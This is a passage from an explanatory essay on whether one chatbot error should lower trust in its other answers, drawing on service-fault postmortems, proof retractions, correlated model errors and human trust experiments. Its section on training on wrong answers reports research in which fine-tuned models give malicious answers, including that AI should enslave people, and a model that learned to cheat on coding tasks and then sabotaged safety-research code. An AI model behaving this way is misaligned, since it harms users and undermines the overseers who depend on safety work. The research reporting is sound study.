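A user often loses little by starting a new conversation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) classified 36.4% of the turns in real conversations as largely self-contained, and found that models could often answer about as well with much less of the history. Other turns need the history, such as a request to shorten the second paragraph of a letter the chatbot has just written. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) therefore has a second model collect the user's requirements, pick out the earlier work that looks correct, and restart from those alone. In tests on real conversations, an AI judge preferred the resulting replies to ones based on the full history. A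 user can do much the same by opening a new conversation and pasting in the lease and her facts, but not the chatbot's earlier interpretation of them.

### Faults in the service

A fault in the servers that run a good model can make its answers worse on every subject until somebody fixes the servers.

Anthropic had three such faults at once in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. The others put odd characters or broken code in some replies and caused a system to pick lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one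 message sent to the wrong server, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same faulty server, according to a summary of Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

That last detail strongly affects how much an error on one subject should lower trust in answers on others. Suppose that, in every subject, a normal server gets 5% of questions wrong and a faulty one gets 25% wrong (both rates are invented), and that the next message will go to the same server as the last.

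| Share of requests going to faulty servers | Chance that the next answer is wrong, before any error | After one error | Chance that the server is faulty, after one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2% | 6.0% | 5% |
| 16% | 8.2% | 14.8% | 49% |

One arithmetic error would lower expected accuracy on the lease by nearly seven points in the worst hour, and by less than one point on a day with few faults. This drop applies in full to unrelated subjects, but only while the user stays on the same server. After a repair the next week, she could infer nothing from the error about the answers she was getting.

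A second case came in the spring of 2026, when users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The deletion was meant to happen once after an hour's pause, but then happened on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
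- On 16 April it told the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. One later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Users therefore can't know exactly what they are getting from a model's name alone, and a benchmark score from one route may not hold for another. The three changes affected different users at different times, so Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation.

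For a user, the clearest signs of a service fault are a sudden change and mistakes in several subjects on the same day, especially strange ones such as foreign characters in an English reply. Starting a new conversation may not help if it goes to the same server. If it goes to a different one and the mistakes stop, she may wrongly blame the old conversation. To check for a fault, she can look at the company's status page, or keep 20 questions with known answers and run them again. A model that normally gets 95% right would get 14 or fewer right by chance only about once in 3,000 runs, but a set that small would not reveal a drop of 3%.

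### Training on wrong answers

Unlike the faults described so far, further training changes the model itself. Training it on bad answers in one field can affect its behaviour in others.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant gave users code with security holes without warning them. They then asked it questions that had nothing to do with programming. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. They called this effect emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the user in the examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class, so it seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

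In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect from wrong advice. Training a model on incorrect answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, led to malicious replies in others. They compared the model's internal activity before and after the training and found a pattern they call a toxic persona, which was most active in text voiced by morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made the model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Training on a few hundred good answers was enough to restore the model.

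Training a model on bad answers in one subject can damage its answers in others, because general misbehaviour is, in effect, easier to learn than misbehaviour confined to that subject. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, trained a model to give bad answers only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training settled on general misbehaviour, which fitted the examples better and was less sensitive to small disturbances.

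The experimenters deliberately trained these models on bad examples and then stopped. A company releasing a model normally mixes its data, trains the model further to be helpful and harmless, and tests it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research digest, reports a finding that such steps suppress emergent misalignment on the standard tests. But a model can pass those tests and still misbehave in situations they don't cover.

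Two other experiments come closer to what a company might do by accident. Owain Evans, a co-author of the original experiment, describes one by Anthropic in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks began to misbehave more broadly, and tried to sabotage work on a real codebase for safety research. Models sometimes find ways to cheat in ordinary training, so this can start without anyone putting bad advice in the training data.

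The other concerns how training data is screened. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had a misaligned model write lists of numbers, and filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. They then trained a second model on the remaining lists, and it became misaligned too. Companies often train one model on another's output, so this could happen without anyone intending it. But the effect depended on both models starting from the same or a closely matching underlying model, so lists from an unrelated model would probably have been harmless.

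The experiments show that a model trained on bad advice gives malicious answers on other subjects. Someone deciding about a lease has to reason in the other direction, from a wrong answer to whether the model had such training. That is very unlikely for a major company's chatbot, because wrong answers have so many more common causes. Miscounting some mugs is hardly evidence of it. Advice that would plainly hurt her, or hostile replies on several unrelated subjects, would be much stronger evidence and a good reason to stop using the chatbot altogether. The risk is also higher with a small firm's specialised chatbot if the firm trained it further on material nobody had checked.

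### Three withdrawn proofs

One error can affect several answers when they depend on one another. OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two used a construction that relied on that argument.

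So the error spread to the papers that depended on it but did not affect other papers, even those on neighbouring topics. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch, to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify which papers relied on which. OpenAI did not attribute those changes to the sign error. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that an error had cascaded, and suspects that people will find more.

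How much the withdrawal should lower a reader's trust in the other 719 manuscripts depends on how many errors she already expected. The three withdrawn papers count as one piece of evidence because they share a single mistake. About 55% of the manuscripts, or roughly 400, came without any code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A reader who expected 5% of those to contain a fatal error would already expect about 20 errors, so finding one on the first day is no reason to expect more. A reader who thought the model never made such mistakes should change her mind much more.

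The papers with computer-checked proofs need no such adjustment. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails, for example because of a sign error. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in his slides *Lean* that nobody has to trust the author or the tools that found the proof, only the kernel. The kernel had a bug in 2026, but people can check a proof with more than one independent kernel.

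A proof that passes verification is correct whether it came from a careful mathematician or a model that had just miscounted some mugs, so under Bayes' rule the author's record no longer affects how much to trust the proof. Mathematicians also value verification for their own work, because a tiny error can otherwise undermine results they have spent a long time building, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes.

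The reader has to check that the computer proved the theorem she cares about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of code. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. But the code uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so its statement is false because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Of 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper.

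A proof assistant's kernel can't check advice about a lease, but the user can check parts of the advice without trusting the chatbot. If the chatbot quotes clause 14, the user can compare the quotation with the lease, and a quotation that matches is as reliable as one from a solicitor. The chatbot's record still matters in judging whether the clause means what the chatbot claims.

### When a second model agrees

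Many people check a chatbot's answer by asking another chatbot, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they made mistakes independently. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and developers train them in similar ways, so they often make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models, which people are most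 likely to consult, also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

The table compares two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. In the first column, their errors are independent. In the second, when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time (an invented figure), and when both are wrong, they give the same answer in 60% of cases.

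| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 70% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1.3% | 6% |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 2.7% | 4% |
| Only one right | 32% | 20% |
| Chance that a shared answer is right | 98% | 92% |
| Chance that the first model is right if they disagree | 46% | 42% |

Agreement still raises the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 92%. But the remaining 8% risk of error is about four times what the user would calculate if she assumed independence. The correlation hardly changes the effect of disagreement, which in both columns lowers the first model's chance of being right to less than half. A second model is therefore quite useful for finding answers that need checking.

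On trick questions, agreement between models can be a sign that the answer is wrong. If two of Opper's 53 models were picked at random and agreed about the car wash, their answer would be wrong 94% of the time. For the lease, a third or fourth chatbot would add less than the second did. A solicitor or the relevant statute would add more, because neither is likely to repeat a mistake the chatbots share.

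## How people judge a language model after one answer

Most people who see a chatbot miscount some mugs form an impression and carry it to the next question, without checking benchmark correlations or repeating the original question in new conversations. Researchers study carry-over, meaning how far a changed belief about one subject changes the belief about another. They show people how an AI answers some questions, then ask how well they expect it to answer different ones. People seem to carry some distrust into other subjects, though probably not much after a single error. They also react more strongly to errors that look stupid, but the experiments that show this didn't test whether the reaction carries over to other subjects.

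### Which questions people connect

In the survey for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model. Its 16,347 questions covered an unusually wide range of subjects. They came from the 57 subjects in MMLU, which include law, mathematics and literature, and from 22 of the reasoning tasks in BBH. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions.

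In a pilot that paired questions at random, most estimates didn't change at all after people saw one answer. The survey covered 79 tasks, so two random questions nearly always came from different tasks. People therefore don't treat every answer as evidence about everything else.

To avoid collecting thousands of unchanged estimates, Vafa and colleagues searched for pairs that changed people's minds. After each stage of the survey, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do this. They then drew most of the next stage's pairs from the 10% that BERT ranked highest. The seven stages produced 18,480 judgements. For a final test, at least eight people judged each of another 492 pairs. The majority view on each pair counted as one judgement, bringing the total to 18,972.

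BERT predicted the changes in the test pairs fairly well, with an AUC of 0.81. A formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also used whether the two questions came from the same task scored 0.69. People's inferences therefore depend on details of the questions that a subject label doesn't capture. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change people's estimates for a question about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television sitcom would not change those for basic arithmetic.

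Vafa and colleagues then had BERT predict people's reactions to 10,000 random pairs. On average, the predicted probability that people would change their estimate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. Random pairs nearly always come from two different tasks, so this suggests that a wrong answer on one task would change people's estimates for another a little under half the time. The true figure may be lower, because BERT was trained mostly on pairs chosen because they were likely to change beliefs. The prediction also counts any change, so a one-point drop counts as much as a 40-point one.

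One error can be stronger evidence than one correct answer, as in the earlier example with two kinds of system, so the difference between 0.46 and 0.32 doesn't show that people are unfair to AI.

Vafa and colleagues describe a predicted reaction that resembles a response to a blunder. If a model answers a basic question about colour correctly, people are unlikely to change their estimate of how well it will answer a complex chemistry question, but they are more likely to change it if the model gets the colour question wrong. The researchers suggest that people may be judging how hard each question is, but warn that this interpretation of a few examples doesn't always hold.

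### Why GPT-4 scored both best and worst

The survey also allowed Vafa and colleagues to check whether people's expectations match what models can do. They took eight models, all from 2023, and 500 random pairs of questions. For each pair, BERT estimated what a person would believe about the second question after seeing the model's answer to the first. They compared that belief, $b$, with whether the model got the second question right ($y=1$) or wrong ($y=0$), using the score

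$$yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

The first term rewards confidence in right answers and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the wrong answers matter. A person who weights wrong answers by $\alpha$ should use a model only when she is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ sure its answer is right, so the confidence threshold is 50% for a weight of 1 and 99% for a weight of 99. Dividing the total by its highest possible value puts every score between 0 and 1.

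At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and the small model Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca had the best score, 0.392, and GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379.

Suppose people think a model's next answer is 65% likely to be right after they see it get a question right, and 55% likely after they see it get one wrong. Suppose also that a strong model gets 85% of questions right and a weak one gets 45%, and that for either model, success on one question is unrelated to success on the next.

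| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief that the next answer is right | 63.5% | 59.5% |
| Score at the 50% threshold | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Score at the 99% threshold | 0.38 | 0.41 |

People trust the strong model slightly more because they see it succeed more often. At the 50% threshold this helps its score, since most of its answers are right. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong, and they doubt the strong model's less. The reversal can therefore happen whenever a good record makes people more confident without helping them tell which questions the model will fail, even if GPT-4 doesn't fail in especially surprising places.

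The gap at 99% is only 0.013, and GPT-4 presumably got only a minority of the 500 questions wrong, so the gap could be due to chance. The score is also, in effect, an average per wrong answer, so it ignores how many wrong answers there are. In the example, the weak model gives more than three times as many, so a cautious person would not be safer with Alpaca.

Vafa and colleagues also give examples in which a model's success on one question made people too confident about another. Participants who saw Llama-2 70B, a large open model of the time, solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do a line of arithmetic, which it got wrong. The model also kept track of one football player through a series of position swaps, then failed a nearly identical question.

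These models are long out of date, and the expectations may be too. When the survey was done, most people had known about chatbots for a year or two at most, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's inferences to change as they become more familiar with the technology.

### Failing an easy problem

Dreyfuss and Raux used the 414 mathematics problems described earlier to test whether people expect an AI to struggle with the same problems that humans do. ChatGPT 3.5 did about equally well however hard the problems were for humans, so someone who knew this would have given it roughly the same chance of solving each one.

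The 911 participants who judged ChatGPT each worked through ten problems and estimated the chance that it had got each one right, with small payments for accuracy. On average they gave it about a 90% chance on the problems that people find easiest and 65% on the hardest. These estimates were too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. Another 222 participants judged a randomly chosen human instead, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply as the problems got harder. This suggests that people only partly expect an AI to find the same problems hard as humans do, or that they think an AI is generally better at mathematics.

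The second half of the experiment dealt with mistakes. Each participant estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one very hard problem, learned whether it had solved a different problem, and then estimated the chance again. The second problem was either very easy or hard for people.

The regression that Dreyfuss and Raux report implies that ChatGPT's failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by only about 5 points more than its failure on a hard one. Difficulty mattered more after successes, where a hard success raised estimates by about 13 points more than an easy one. For the human test-taker, an easy failure lowered estimates by about 11 points more than a hard one, roughly double the difference for ChatGPT.

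Dreyfuss and Raux offer a possible reason for the small effect of easy failures. Participants were predicting performance on a very hard problem, so a failure on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant, which would partly offset the extra surprise of an easy failure. If so, a blunder would lower people's expectations for other easy questions more than it lowered them here. All the problems were mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show whether failing a simple sum makes people doubt an answer about a lease.

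### Two useless answers about a car seat

A second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the closest match to the user's question in a stock of prepared questions and shows the prepared answer instead of writing its own. People have checked all of these answers, so when Dewey fails, it is usually giving good advice on the wrong question.

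Dreyfuss and Raux picked five pairs of failures from real conversations. In each pair, two users asked the same thing in different words and got answers that parents rated equally useless. But parents thought a reasonable person was much more likely to make one of the two misunderstandings. In one pair, the users asked which brand of car seat to buy. The reasonable failure was an answer about where in the car to install the seat, and the unreasonable one was about brands of baby food.

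The 905 participants were parents or hoped to become parents. Each saw three useful answers and then two failures, either both reasonable or both unreasonable. After each answer they rated their trust and estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly. The estimates fell 80% more after the unreasonable failures than after the reasonable ones, and trust fell 75% more.

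The participants' behaviour changed too. At the end they could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who saw the reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, about 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and about 6 in the second (1.3%) used it. These numbers are small, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

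Because people rated the errors equally useless, this is good evidence that they react to how absurd an error looks, independently of how much harm it does. It's less clear that this reaction is mistaken. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey is highly accurate overall and that its strange mistakes are weaker evidence about its ability than they would be about a person's. But they didn't compare good and poor chatbots to see which make absurd mistakes more often, and the likelihood ratio depends on that. A matching program that confuses car seats with baby food could well be worse than one that only confuses two questions about car seats.

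Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist that human projection is an error. For someone who knows almost nothing about how an AI works, what she knows about people may be a sensible starting point. She will make mistakes, but she may learn faster than someone who treats every type of question as a separate case.

### All or nothing

Human projection can also make people trust an AI too widely. Dreyfuss and Raux model a person who repeatedly decides whether to give easy and hard tasks to an AI or to other people, and who fully believes that the AI finds the same things hard as people do. If she sees it beat people at the hard tasks, she concludes that it is more able and must beat them at the easy tasks too, so she ends up giving it every task. If it does badly enough, she gives it none. In the model, she never settles on using it for only one kind of task, even when that would be best.

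In this model, giving the AI nothing is always a stable outcome, because a person who never uses the AI never sees anything that could change her mind. Similarly, a user who abandons a chatbot after one blunder won't see any later answers that could change hers.

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux had people assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a random human or an AI, and see whether the one they chose solved each problem. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then made one final decision about who should solve ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI was the best choice, with an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving them all to the AI.

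Half the participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and appeared to type out its answers. The other half saw a "black box" without any human features. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

These figures come from small groups of 59 and 58 people, so the difference between 34% and 15% is about 11 people. In an earlier sample of 309, people also gave everything to the AI less often when it was a black box, but they didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that sample hadn't realised which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI from the start, although adjusting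 for those expectations hardly changed the result.

Participants who expected Morgan to do well on easy problems also tended to expect it to do well on hard ones. This link was weaker for the black box and had disappeared by the end of the 60 rounds. How human an AI seems may therefore affect how far people generalize from one result to other tasks. ChatGPT and Claude, which converse in the first person, are more like Morgan than the black box.

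### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues studied whether people's judgments of an AI carry over between tasks that have little in common. They gave 240 American adults a simulated AI assistant that judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In every round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

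People carried over part of their estimate from one task to the next. In the main analysis, a participant whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. In a simpler analysis, the difference was 4.3 points. Biswas and colleagues treat zero carryover as rational, which is debatable when the same system does all three tasks.

The participants acted on these estimates. After adjusting for their confidence in their own answers, an estimate 10 points higher was associated with about 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer. If 3 of those 10 points carried over to the next task, the odds there would be about 6% higher, which is a small but real effect on reliance.

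Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but by only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, one error should have lowered a user's estimate from 90% to 85.7%. With half that adjustment, her estimate would fall only to about 88%.

Under Bayes' rule, how far an estimate should move depends on how firm the earlier opinion was. To measure that firmness, Biswas and colleagues asked participants before each task how one right or one wrong answer would change their minds. Under the strictest quality checks, they could use only 3,430 updates from the 7,200 rounds, but looser checks gave nearly the same result, between 0.47 and 0.49 of the Bayesian rate. People are probably not very good at predicting their own reactions, and noise in those predictions can make the measured rate too low, so the true rate may be more than half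 the Bayesian one.

### Did the first task cause the change?

The 3 points out of 10 come from relating two estimates by the same person, so something other than carry-over could explain them. People who trust automation more than others may give higher estimates throughout.

There is good reason to suspect that people's general trust in automation explains some of the carry-over. Before the experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire measuring that trust on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with starting estimates 8.4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues found that carry-over stayed the same after they adjusted for how much participants knew about AI and how much they enjoyed thinking, but they did not adjust for the trust score.

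An analysis in the paper's appendix compares each participant only with herself, which removes all stable differences between people. The carry-over then falls from 3 points out of 10 to 0.4 and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. So a large part of the original figure may come from people's general disposition.

But that analysis probably overcorrects. Each participant gives only two starting estimates that follow an earlier task, one for the second task and one for the third. The method checks whether a participant's starting estimate rose when her estimate at the end of the preceding task rose. If she happens to start the second task with an unusually high estimate, she will tend to finish it with a high estimate too, but her starting estimate for the third task will look low by comparison. This can hide real carry-over.

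The random order of the tasks gives cleaner evidence, because chance, not disposition, decided whether a participant came to travel planning straight from grammar, where the AI was right 30% of the time, or from pictures, where it was right 90% of the time. In another analysis in the appendix, each extra point of actual accuracy in the previous task raised the next starting estimate by 0.088 points, a statistically significant effect. A previous task with 90% accuracy instead of 30% therefore raised the starting estimate by about 5 points.

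Six more errors in ten answers lowered people's expectations for an unrelated task by about 5 points, or slightly less than one point per error. This may be an underestimate, because by the third task everyone had seen the AI do both of the others, and only their order differed.

When Biswas and colleagues include both actual accuracy and the participant's closing estimate in one analysis, the effect of accuracy shrinks to 0.018 and is no longer significant. They conclude that accuracy affects the next task only by changing the participant's impression. That seems plausible, and the errors may still have had an effect, since they would be expected to work by changing that impression.

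Because the AI always did badly at grammar and well at pictures, randomizing the task order doesn't separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of the kind of task. Participants may have rated the AI lower after the grammar task because they thought checking sentences should be easy for a computer, not because it made seven mistakes in ten. Biswas and colleagues fixed the accuracies this way to reflect how hard the tasks are for real systems. They could have avoided the problem by randomly assigning the three accuracies to the three tasks for each participant, who would still have seen a poor, a middling and a good performance.

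The study's main analysis relates each starting estimate only to the task just before it, so it can't show that a first impression counts for more than a later one. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a separate study of students using an AI agent, still cites the result as suggesting that early interactions have a disproportionate effect on later delegation.

### Noticing the error

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and asked about their trust before and after revealing whether the answer was right. Some participants also saw a label with the chatbot's confidence or its sources. These labels slightly affected trust at first, but had no effect once people knew whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever label they saw.

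Each participant saw only one topic, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong answer about gardening lowers trust in medical advice. None of the 2026 experiments described here tested this by showing a random half of participants an error in one subject and then asking everyone about another. Vafa and colleagues came closer in a 2024 survey, where they asked about other subjects after a single wrong answer, but their main results cover how often estimates changed, not by how much.

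An error can lower trust only if the user finds out about it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-option questions and then discuss five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. In the first experiment, 123 students had four conversations with a model that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. A fifth conversation tested how far they still followed its advice.

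Across the experiments, when participants got feedback after each conversation, they followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they still followed the wrong model 48% of the time, and the right one 38%. Jones and colleagues also found that people generally relied heavily on the model at first and became more cautious only when they saw it fail.

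The distrust in this study probably did carry over from one subject to another. Of the 30 questions, 15 were about physics, 6 about probability, 5 about facts and 4 about logic, so two questions picked at random would come from different categories 69% of the time. But Jones and colleagues chose questions partly by how confident each participant was, not at random. Unlike a single miscount, four wrong answers in a row on mixed questions also give people good reason to distrust a model in general.

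Blunders may affect people's opinions so much partly because people get immediate feedback on them. Anyone can see at once that a chatbot has miscounted four mugs, but a tenant who gets a wrong answer about her lease may not find out for months, if ever. The errors that shape her trust are therefore mostly ones she could have caught herself, and she gets the least feedback on the subjects where she most needs the chatbot.

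Outside experiments, many people say that errors haven't changed their trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. All but five used language models. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

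These answers don't measure whether distrust carries over to unrelated subjects, and they measure trust itself only roughly. People described their own past reactions, and there was no earlier measurement for comparison. Ryser and colleagues recruited them through a university, LinkedIn and email. About two thirds said they had experienced a hallucination, and another 14% weren't sure. Some people may also have answered "no change" because they never trusted chatbots and had little trust to lose.

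The survey included an example of a hallucination, which seems to have lowered some participants' trust. After seeing it, one wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wondered whether to stop using it. Both reactions show very strong carry-over from one example to every answer.

About 11% reported almost the opposite habit, saying they adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, but 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. This looks more like a change in reliance than in trust, since the chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on how much the user needs it to be.

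When a person and an AI work together, people may not blame the AI for a failure. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 219 participants judged a technician who worked with AI support. When the technician failed, participants trusted the technician less on all three measures, but their trust in the AI did not change significantly. Similarly, if a solicitor uses a chatbot and gives a client bad advice, the client may lose faith in the solicitor but still ask the same chatbot about her lease.

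## How distrust spreads between automated aids

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied whether people who lose trust in one part of a system also lose trust in the rest. They worked mostly with the automatic controls of factories and aircraft, and their experiments gave conflicting results about how far the distrust spreads.

### Functions and components

In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray report an experiment in which people supervised a simulated pasteurisation plant and could work a control by hand or leave it to the automation. People who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also trusted another function of that component less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems.

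Any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered people's trust, even a fault that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. People used the automation they trusted and did the other work by hand, so even a harmless error can change how much they rely on automation.

If chatbot users behave the same way, how far one blunder spreads distrust will depend on whether they see the chatbot as one component with many functions or as several components in one product. The first view is more accurate when a single model writes every answer. But ChatGPT's voice mode could pass questions to a stronger model, and someone who only hears the voice may not know which model is answering.

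Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, use the term functional specificity for the degree to which a person's trust in each function of a system reflects how good that function is, rather than the system as a whole. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of arithmetic questions right and 65% of questions about leases, and a user whose trust is not specific expects 80% on both. She is right on average, but she will check sums that don't need it and accept too many answers about her lease.

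Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, meaning how closely trust follows changes in a system's performance over time. A user with high temporal specificity would distrust a chatbot during a server fault and trust it again after the repair.

Their review suggests why distrust might spread. People base their trust on what a system does, how it works and why its designers built it, and they infer one of these from another. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount mugs has learned something about how well it counts. If she concludes that it only strings likely words together without working anything out, she has formed a belief about how it works, and that belief applies to its answers about leases as much as to its count of mugs.

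### One faulty gauge

Keller and Rice tested whether people judge each automated aid by its own record (component-specific trust) or treat several aids as one unit (system-wide trust). In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants steered through a simulated drone mission while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid whose advice they could ignore. The aids differed in reliability. In the version of the experiment described in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), an aid was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time.

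If distrust spreads between aids, people should follow a perfect aid less when another aid alongside it is unreliable. If trust is component-specific, the unreliable aid should make no difference. Keller and Rice concluded that it did make a difference, and that participants combined their experience of both aids into one overall estimate of reliability.

Someone who did exactly that would expect every aid to be as good as the average. The table shows what would follow if one aid were right 70% of the time and all the others were always right.

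| Number of aids | Average reliability | Perfect aids underrated by | Faulty aid overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.3% | 3.8 points | 26.3 points |

When people average their trust across more aids, a bad aid lowers their trust in the good ones less, but they overrate the bad one more. A chatbot user who averaged over fifty subjects would hardly lower her trust in its answers about leases after finding it terrible at arithmetic, but she would make the more serious mistake of continuing to trust its arithmetic.

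With only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system, so Rice and Geels repeated the experiment with four. They also told participants how reliable each aid was. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) reports that information and feedback improved people's overall performance in a four-gauge task. But judging by how often people agreed with each aid, they still largely trusted the aids as a single system.

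In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) used eight gauges, each with its own automated aid. The first aid was right 70% of the time and the other seven never erred. The faulty aid either gave false alarms, warning of failures that hadn't happened, or missed real failures. Both kinds of error made people less ready to act on alarms from the seven perfect aids and less willing to leave a gauge alone while its aid was silent. False alarms had the larger effect on both behaviours.

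Someone who checks a gauge after a false alarm finds nothing wrong, so she can hardly overlook the mistake. She may never notice a miss unless she was already watching the gauge. That could explain the difference, and it would fit how people react to chatbot errors they can see at once.

These experiments can't show whether trust in the good aids falls less when there are more of them, as averaging predicts, because the experiments differed in more than the number of aids. The two-gauge experiment used false alarms and had people steer at the same time, while Rice and Geels used misses and no steering.

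This spread of distrust is also harder to justify than it is with a chatbot. Participants could see that the good aids were repeatedly right, just as the teacher already knew how good her pupil's French was when the pupil got a sum wrong. A tenant who has never tested a chatbot on leases has no such record to weigh against a miscount. Still, an hour in a laboratory gives only a short record, and a participant might reasonably suspect that one program was driving all the gauges.

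*Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), a master's thesis, found the same pattern with drones. Participants monitored two simulated drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable.

### Oxygen masks

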